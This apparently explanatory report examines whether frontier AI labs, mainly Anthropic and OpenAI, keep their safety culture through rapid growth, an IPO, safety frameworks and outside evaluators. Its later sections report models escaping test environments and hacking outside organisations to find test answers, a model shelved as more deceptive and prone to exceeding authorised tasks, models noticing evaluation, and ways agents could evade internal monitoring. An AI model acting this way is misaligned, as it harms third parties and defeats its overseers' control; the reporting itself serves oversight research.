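New staff can also change after they arrive, through what sociologists call socialisation. They learn from managers and colleagues what the organisation values, and some come to value it themselves. To include this in the formula, let s be the share of those arriving without the motivation who acquire it within the year, and replace h with h + s(1 − h). If s is 30%, the company in the example ends the year at 61% instead of 47%. To stay at 80%, it would need an s of 72%, which would be hard to achieve in one year.

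In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll simulated this process on a computer. Each employee had a score for how fully they had absorbed the culture that management wanted. Recruits' starting scores depended on how selective the firm was. Managers and colleagues then influenced employees, especially newcomers, and people who fitted badly were more likely to leave. They ran the model for several types of organisation, with different rates of hiring, growth and departure. The cultures generally settled at a stable level, and rapid growth and turnover did less damage than one might expect. Sometimes they helped, because they replaced long-standing employees who fitted badly with people whom the firm could still influence.

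This is the best theoretical reason to think that a lab can grow quickly and keep its culture. But the result depends on managers continuing to want the same culture and on misfits leaving. Commercial pressure could change what managers want, and an employee who dislikes the culture may stay for several years rather than give up valuable shares.

Each newcomer also has fewer veterans to learn from. In the example, the company has 1.8 newcomers for each remaining veteran, whereas at 20% growth it has three veterans for each newcomer. Newcomers who mostly meet other newcomers will learn the company's habits from people who are still guessing what those habits are.

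Anthropic relies heavily on its chief executive to maintain its culture. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the company's culture was good, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Every two weeks he speaks to the staff for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. Employees call the talk the "Dario Vision Quest", and a large fraction attend in person or online. Between talks, he answers questions and posts his thoughts on the company's Slack.

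A talk like this scales well because it takes no more time to give to 5,000 people than to 500. A new engineer can learn from an hour's talk what the boss believes, but not what happens to people who delay a launch. They learn that from their own manager, who may also be new.

The beliefs that newcomers absorb also matter. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces much of its report. Staff reportedly treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Someone can sincerely hold both beliefs and conclude that Anthropic should go faster. A former employee described a pervasive attitude at the company that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible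 to acquire more power". If newcomers learn to think this way, socialising more of them would make the company more united but not more careful.

Amodei thinks Anthropic has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of making everyone feel the mission, but nobody has published a measurement that would confirm this. A useful survey would ask recruits the same anonymous questions about safety and speed in their first week and again a year later. It would also count the people who left in between, since otherwise it would look as if the doubters who left had been persuaded.

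French-Owen's account suggests that socialisation at OpenAI was patchy. Culture varied greatly between teams, and the longest-serving staff were the most likely to see the company as a research lab or a non-profit meant to do good. Many of the engineers came from Meta, and in several ways OpenAI had come to resemble early Meta. Newcomers can care about safety and still change what the company means by it. French-Owen believed that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, and that more people worked on safety than outsiders thought, though mostly on present dangers such as abuse and self-harm.

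OpenAI's leaders describe a more unified company. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, the executive Fidji Simo wrote that she was most struck by how deeply OpenAI had stayed anchored to research, safety and its long-term mission. Simo had joined four months earlier, so she could not compare the culture with how it was before the growth.

Experienced recruits may be harder to socialise than beginners because they bring habits from earlier jobs. The share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% in a year, according to the-geek.ru. An engineer with 15 years at a big technology company may have better judgement than a graduate, but also firmer ideas about how long a safety review should take.

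### What happened to young technology companies

The best evidence from real companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, which has tracked 167 young technology firms in Silicon Valley since 1994. The researchers asked each founder whether they had an organisational model in mind when they started the company, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one now. Two researchers then separately coded the transcripts for what was meant to keep people at the firm, how the firm would control their work and how it would select them.

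The answers fell into five models. In the engineering model, the most common, people came for challenging work, were hired for specific skills and answered to their peers. Firms using the star model recruited elite people for their long-term potential and left them alone. Those using the commitment model chose people for cultural fit and relied on a family-like emotional bond to keep them. Of the other two models, one relied on formal procedures and the other on direct orders from the boss. Anthropic's recruitment looks closest to the commitment model, while xAI's emphasis on ability and hard problems is closer to the engineering model.

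*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) examined annual staff turnover at more than 100 of these firms between 1991 and 1995. Turnover rose where leaders changed the model, and the extra turnover hurt later revenue growth. The departures seemed concentrated among the most senior employees, a pattern the researchers called "old guard disenchantment". *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that companies that changed the founder's model were three times more likely to fail than those that kept it.

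Commitment firms have particular difficulty with growth. In an earlier paper from the project, Hannan et al. found that the star and commitment models were less stable than the engineering model, although firms that began with them were more likely to go public. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that formal or top-down management works better as a company grows, but that moving to it from a commitment model is dangerous. Some firms made the change under pressure from investors, often when money was short.

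Some of the association may run the other way, since a firm in trouble is more likely both to change how it manages people and to lose them. The researchers also relied on founders' memories of events that were typically about six years old, and they counted unclear answers as the engineering model. They measured revenue and survival rather than safety. Still, the study identifies a loss that the dilution formula misses. If a few dozen people leave a company of 5,000, the percentages barely change, but if those people are the ones who remember why a rule exists, the rule may not last long. Anthropic had kept its most senior early staff as of April 2026, when all seven co-founders were still there, according to Observer.

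### Wealth and the reported split at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Nine days later, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Hundreds of employees may have become millionaires, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* notes that the company's filing does not disclose individual holdings. Who can cash out, and when, also depends on taxes, staged limits on selling, and vesting (the schedule on which employees gain ownership of their shares).

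The company had once been uneasy about much smaller luxuries. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, writes that a recruiter in 2022 asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* retells how a sushi chef served dinner at the office one evening and a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred "rice and beans". Vendrov left in April 2023, before any of his equity had vested. He was already worried that the company was putting commercial products first, a concern that predates most of its growth. He warns that he worked from memory and saw only a small part of the company.

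By August 2026, Amodei was reportedly concerned that some recruits were coming for the money, a report that Eastern Eye attributes to one person familiar with internal discussions. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company made up of true believers, effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls". Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, supplied many of the early staff. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people's accounts cannot show how large each group is, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision.

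Staff who joined at different times may differ in their finances as well as their outlook. Kedrosky argues that newer employees may hold stock at much higher prices than early employees do. If so, an early employee would stay rich even if the share price fell by half, while someone who joined in the autumn of 2026 might lose much of their expected gain. The newest staff would then have the least experience of the old culture and be the least able to afford a delay.

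Outside shareholders can do less about this than they could at most companies, because the founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. But employees are shareholders too. An engineer with $4 million in shares who expects a delay to cut the price by 10% stands to lose $400,000. Few people would knowingly release a dangerous model for that sum, but it is enough to make someone look a little harder for reasons to think a worrying test result was a fluke.

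Wealth can also make people braver. An employee who has sold enough shares to live on for life can object to a launch, or quit, without worrying about the rent. So the effect probably depends on how much of an employee's wealth is already safe and how much is still tied to how the company does over the next year.

Anthropic has tried to give employees who pledge stock to charity more formal say. A special class of employee shares carries votes on certain matters but no right to profits, and Mowshowitz explains that staff receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged. A mission-motivated minority could therefore hold a disproportionate number of those votes. However, the votes do not cover ordinary decisions such as when to release a model, and early employees can more easily make large pledges.

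### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tested the loyalty of other labs' staff by recruiting for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* refers to pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly more than a billion.

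Anthropic kept to its fixed pay and refused to match Meta's offers. Amodei said that several employees had turned Meta down and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". At least two engineers reportedly left for Meta. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo published by Wired that the company was recalibrating pay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had hired a few great people but none of OpenAI's best.

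Both chief executives had an obvious interest in saying that the people who mattered had stayed. Neither said how many employees received a firm offer or how many of those accepted it, and without those numbers readers can't judge how loyal the staff were. Two departures from Anthropic to Meta would mean remarkable loyalty if Meta had approached 200 people there, but no more loyalty than at a good ordinary company if it had approached ten.

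### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), whose platform tracks more than 650 million professionals. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that they measure the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic gives the hiring period as 2021 to early 2023. Fortune (2026) reports a different measure from the data company Zeki, the number of researchers and advanced engineers a lab hires for each one who leaves.

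| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki, from Fortune) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but its lead is less impressive than it looks, because keeping 80% of people for two years means losing about 11% a year. SignalFire's 2026 report puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, though that figure covers all engineers, and new hires tend to leave sooner.

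The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is also tiny. Anthropic was still small in early 2023, and if SignalFire tracked, say, 150 of its employees, three of them deciding differently would have closed the gap. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes a similar point about small headcounts and short histories. The data may also be out of date, since the two engineers who left Anthropic for Meta had not updated their public profiles when TechRepublic wrote about them. And Meta's figure covers a period in which it cut about 21,000 jobs, so many of the people who left may not have done so by choice.

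Zeki's ratio mainly reflects growth. In the dilution formula's terms, it equals (g + a)/a. A company that loses 10% of its staff a year has a ratio of 16 if it grows by 150% and only 3 if it grows by 20%, even though it retains people equally well in both cases. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to 2, and slower hiring could account for some of that. However, a quarter of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, a rival that advertises caution, while 21% went to Meta.

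The SignalFire figures are dated, which matters most for Anthropic. They describe people who joined when the company was small and its shares were not yet worth much. Most of its current staff joined in 2026, and nobody outside the company knows how long they will stay.

### Why people stay

People might stay at Anthropic because they believe in its mission, because their shares keep rising or because nobody has offered them anything better. Meta's 2025 offers count against the last explanation, at least for the few researchers it wanted, but they do little to distinguish between the other two. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its first day of trading put the value at about 28 times that. Shares worth $2 million at the earlier price would have reached some $57 million, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Researchers who turned down Meta may have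 been idealistic, but staying was also very profitable. OpenAI's shares had been rising too, yet its retention was lower, so money alone does not easily explain the difference between the labs.

Legal restrictions can also keep people at a lab. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements to bar some of its British staff from working for a rival for up to a year. California does not enforce such agreements, so differences in staff retention between London and San Francisco may partly reflect differences in contract law.

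Anthropic could use its own records to study why employees stay, by comparing people hired in the month before a funding round with those hired in the month after. Both groups faced roughly the same interview and job market, but the first received shares at a much lower price. If the first group stays considerably longer, the money is keeping them there. If both stay equally long, commitment or a lack of alternatives becomes more likely, and Anthropic could use records of outside offers to distinguish between the two.

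The fall in the share price after the flotation offers another test of why recent hires joined. Those whose shares have lost value have less to gain by staying, so a wave of departures among them would suggest that they came for the money. Palazzolo raised the question of departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began, but limits on selling will delay the answer. Even then, departures will be hard to interpret, because a committed employee might leave as soon as the shares can be sold, to give the money away or start a safety organisation, while someone who came for the money might wait for the next batch to vest. Where people go next and whether they keep their pledges would be better evidence of their motives than the number who leave.

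None of this would show whether staff are committed to safety or simply to Anthropic. The best evidence on that comes from times when the two conflict. Early in 2026, the company dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee that its safeguards were adequate. If mission-motivated employees were staying because of promises like that one, some of them should have objected or left at that point, and retention that spring should have fallen most among people who joined before the company became wealthy.

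## Written safety standards and who can stop a release

The pledge that Anthropic dropped early in 2026 was part of an internal standard, a rule a lab sets for itself. Labs need such rules even if they hire well, because people who all care about safety can still disagree about whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. That disagreement is easier to settle before anyone has announced a launch date. A useful standard specifies which abilities would make a model dangerous, how to test for them and what safeguards they require. It also names who decides whether the safeguards are good enough and who can overrule that decision.

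The best-known internal standards are the labs' safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. xAI's had conditions for halting a release but not development, while Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk level if the company could not reduce the danger.

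### From a threshold to a safeguard

The frameworks are easiest to compare on a single danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry about models that can do AI research, because progress might then outpace the safeguards. The table shows how each company deals with this danger. METR's December 2025 comparison used the same versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

| Step | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
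|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of AI | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a capable engineer would. Critical: AI improves itself, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could automate the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |
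| Test | No fixed tests; staff weigh all the evidence | Automated tests, then closer study | Regular early-warning tests |
| Safeguard | Plans for stronger security, monitoring and outside review | Strict security at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a written case that the risk is acceptable |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a staff group | Company governance bodies |
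| Override | In some cases the board and an outside trust must approve | The board can reverse the decision | Left to the same bodies |

Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's Critical level, since a lab that doubled its pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but could still be far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress in one. For example, if a lab normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, its "effective" computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

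This threshold has already proved hard to apply. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Because that range includes 2, the estimate does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed it, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

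Four days after METR published its report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document stating that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told the American stock market regulator that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

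Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Four months later, and nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it revised the definition to avoid doing so.

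Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company has promised to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, to fund ambitious security research, and to publish externally reviewed risk reports. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. For instance, it thinks labs should be able to show that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper at this step, although its threshold is harder to reach.

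The tests are also getting less reliable. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that models may detect when it is evaluating them, which is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024, partly because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. That is reasonable, but a lab has more room to dispute a body of evidence than a failed test, so more depends on who makes the decision.

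### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose much of the same risk anyway.

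Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. So two founders ordinarily decide whether a model is safe enough. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, so it is a weaker check than it looks.

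At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to governance bodies instead of one named executive. This makes it harder for one person to push a launch through, but also harder to know whom to blame.

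None of these arrangements lets a junior employee stop a release. An Anthropic engineer who thinks the company has broken its policy can file an anonymous report and send it to an executive other than McCandlish. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, so some could notice if the public version were misleading. But the reporting system deals with breaches of the policy, so an engineer who believes that Amodei followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion has to persuade someone with authority or object in another way.

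Outside checks have the same limit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were good. The company has at least been open about small lapses. In 2024 it found that it had completed some tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it judged the risk minimal and responded in part by extending the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Rushed testing may well be worse than late testing, but the company still extended its own deadline after missing it.

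### What happens when a rival goes ahead

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other labs adopted them.

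Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to halt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy applied this pledge to releases as well as development. From 2024, a footnote allowed for lower requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without meeting those requirements. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member compared the old approach to tying the company to the mast.

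Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, which Anthropic says it will match. It makes no promise for the most likely situation, in which several labs are equally advanced and at least one is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

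The argument about rivals is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one badly guarded model, so if a rival has already released one, a second adds little danger. But each lab adds its own risk that a model will sabotage its developer. If three labs each run an independent 2% risk of this, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one lab stops, the chance falls to about 4%, even if the others carry on. An exception for competition should therefore treat misuse and loss of control differently, and neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's rewrite clearly does so.

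Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He credits the company with admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside Anthropic, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments. Mowshowitz is probably right about the damage to trust. Anthropic uses its safety practices to recruit, and a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes difficult to keep gives recruits much less reason to accept lower pay.

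An earlier case began in 2023, when Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, a level of safeguards, before it reached ASL-3, the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company pointed out that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But it had not defined the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

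Frameworks have nevertheless influenced the law, as Anthropic hoped they would. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. That makes breaking a promise legally risky, so it may encourage companies to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a critic of Anthropic, says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the complaint. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate so that the main policy stays focused on catastrophic risks.

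Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals against which it grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. Goals like this can move work forward, but they do not specify when a manager should stop.

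### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A lab's standards can also cover resources. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

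The team's share of computing power would have shrunk even if OpenAI had kept its promise, because the promise covered only a fifth of the company's 2023 capacity. If total capacity had tripled every year, that fifth would have been about 0.7% of the total after three years (0.2/27). OpenAI also never named anyone outside the company to measure the share or decide what counted as alignment work.

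No rival has since made it easy to check how much of its computing power goes to safety either. Anthropic said in September 2026 that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). One week is a small sample, and the company chose both the week and the definition. The figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20% because it excludes computing power that serves customers. If a lab published the same measure every quarter and had an outsider check the categories, people could at least see whether the share was falling.

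### What labs have given up for safety

Amodei has long claimed that Anthropic makes sacrifices to be cautious. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three decisions in 2026 are easier to examine, and none of them seems to have followed from a threshold in a published framework.

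OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Researchers at the company had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards. These were probably internal standards other than the Preparedness Framework, since the version METR compared tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement rather than deception or unauthorised actions.

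OpenAI gave up an October launch and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the direct cost was perhaps a month of sales, plus whatever it had spent on finishing the older model. The company withheld a finished model that had a planned launch date, which is what a release standard is for, though commercial motives could explain much of the decision. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already had an embarrassing summer. The public evidence for the test results comes from OpenAI and from press reports about its internal discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed or whether its successor passed the same tests.

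Anthropic probably gave up more by restricting Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could use its unusual hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it offered the public a model of the same class with additional safeguards. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The current Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so the company seems to have made this choice on general grounds.

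Anthropic may also have had other motives for restricting the model. In the spring of 2026 it was tightening customers' usage limits at busy times because it did not have enough chips, and it would have struggled to offer a demanding new model to everyone. Restricting a model because it is too powerful is also excellent publicity. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made costly choices but thinks that other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, left it little choice in several cases. There was still a real capability to restrict. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how much revenue or lead the company lost by restricting the model.

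Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In its own risk document for the model, Anthropic admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not consider them a significant safety risk.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company would use the time to improve its security and alignment work, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months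 apart.

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, replies that only Anthropic knows the original start date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that the company presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. Anthropic also kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

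The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which makes it hard to argue that investors punished the delay. The rise does not show that they welcomed it, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei is moving in the right direction but that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that six weeks is almost nothing by comparison.

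Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule is simple and measurable, but some research improves both safety and capabilities, and an engineer with a deadline will be tempted to classify it as safety research. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not promise a published log or say that anyone will check whether Anthropic waits the 14 days.

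### Danger before release

Release standards don't address harm that occurs while a lab is still building or testing a model. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, and OpenAI later traced it to its own systems. The agents had escaped their test environment while looking for answers to a test, so checking whether the model was safe to sell would not have prevented the intrusion.

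Other labs besides OpenAI had this problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident in August. In September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. These cases had different causes, and Meta attributed its own to a misconfiguration, but all happened during testing.

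Both OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some work. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Most of that training had resumed by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies asked METR to review the incidents, as Fortune (2026) reports. The pauses delayed work, but stopping after the damage is a much weaker sign of caution than stopping when a test gives a warning.

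METR also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by one METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had deep access to the system. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company now monitors all such runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

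A strict framework would not have revealed those gaps to an outsider, because they concerned what the company did between release decisions. But OpenAI let outsiders look for weaknesses and publish what they found, and then extended its monitoring. A lab that doesn't invite outside reviewers may have a cleaner public record despite having worse gaps.

### What embedded evaluators add

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had embedded six METR employees in the company, with desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that METR's other researchers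 cannot see the group's work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what was removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started, need Anthropic's approval to publish. The terms had been in dispute beforehand because both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. By mid-October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

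The main benefit of embedded evaluators is that they can see what happens between published reports. They could confirm when a delayed training run starts, or whether researchers used a new model during its 14-day wait. Such access let METR reveal publicly, in a separate study of Anthropic's pace of progress, that three unreleased Anthropic models had contributed to the speed-up.

That study also shows the main weakness, since Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both of his reasons may be good, but they will apply to much of the most important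 information about a frontier lab.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Based on Anthropic's size in September, there was one METR evaluator for roughly every 900 employees. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR's main sanction is publicity. METR takes no payment from the labs but accepts free access to their models, and Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

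Timing also limits the outside reviewers' influence. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive a risk report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. Amodei and McCandlish have already approved the report by then, so reviewers could publish a serious objection several weeks after the company has decided to go ahead. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

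## Speaking up, resigning and petitions by staff

Outside reviewers usually hear of a lab's decision after it is made, but employees often know what is coming and can try to change it. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). People who feel loyal to an organisation usually try to fix it before they leave. Managers take complaints more seriously when they know that the person complaining could leave.

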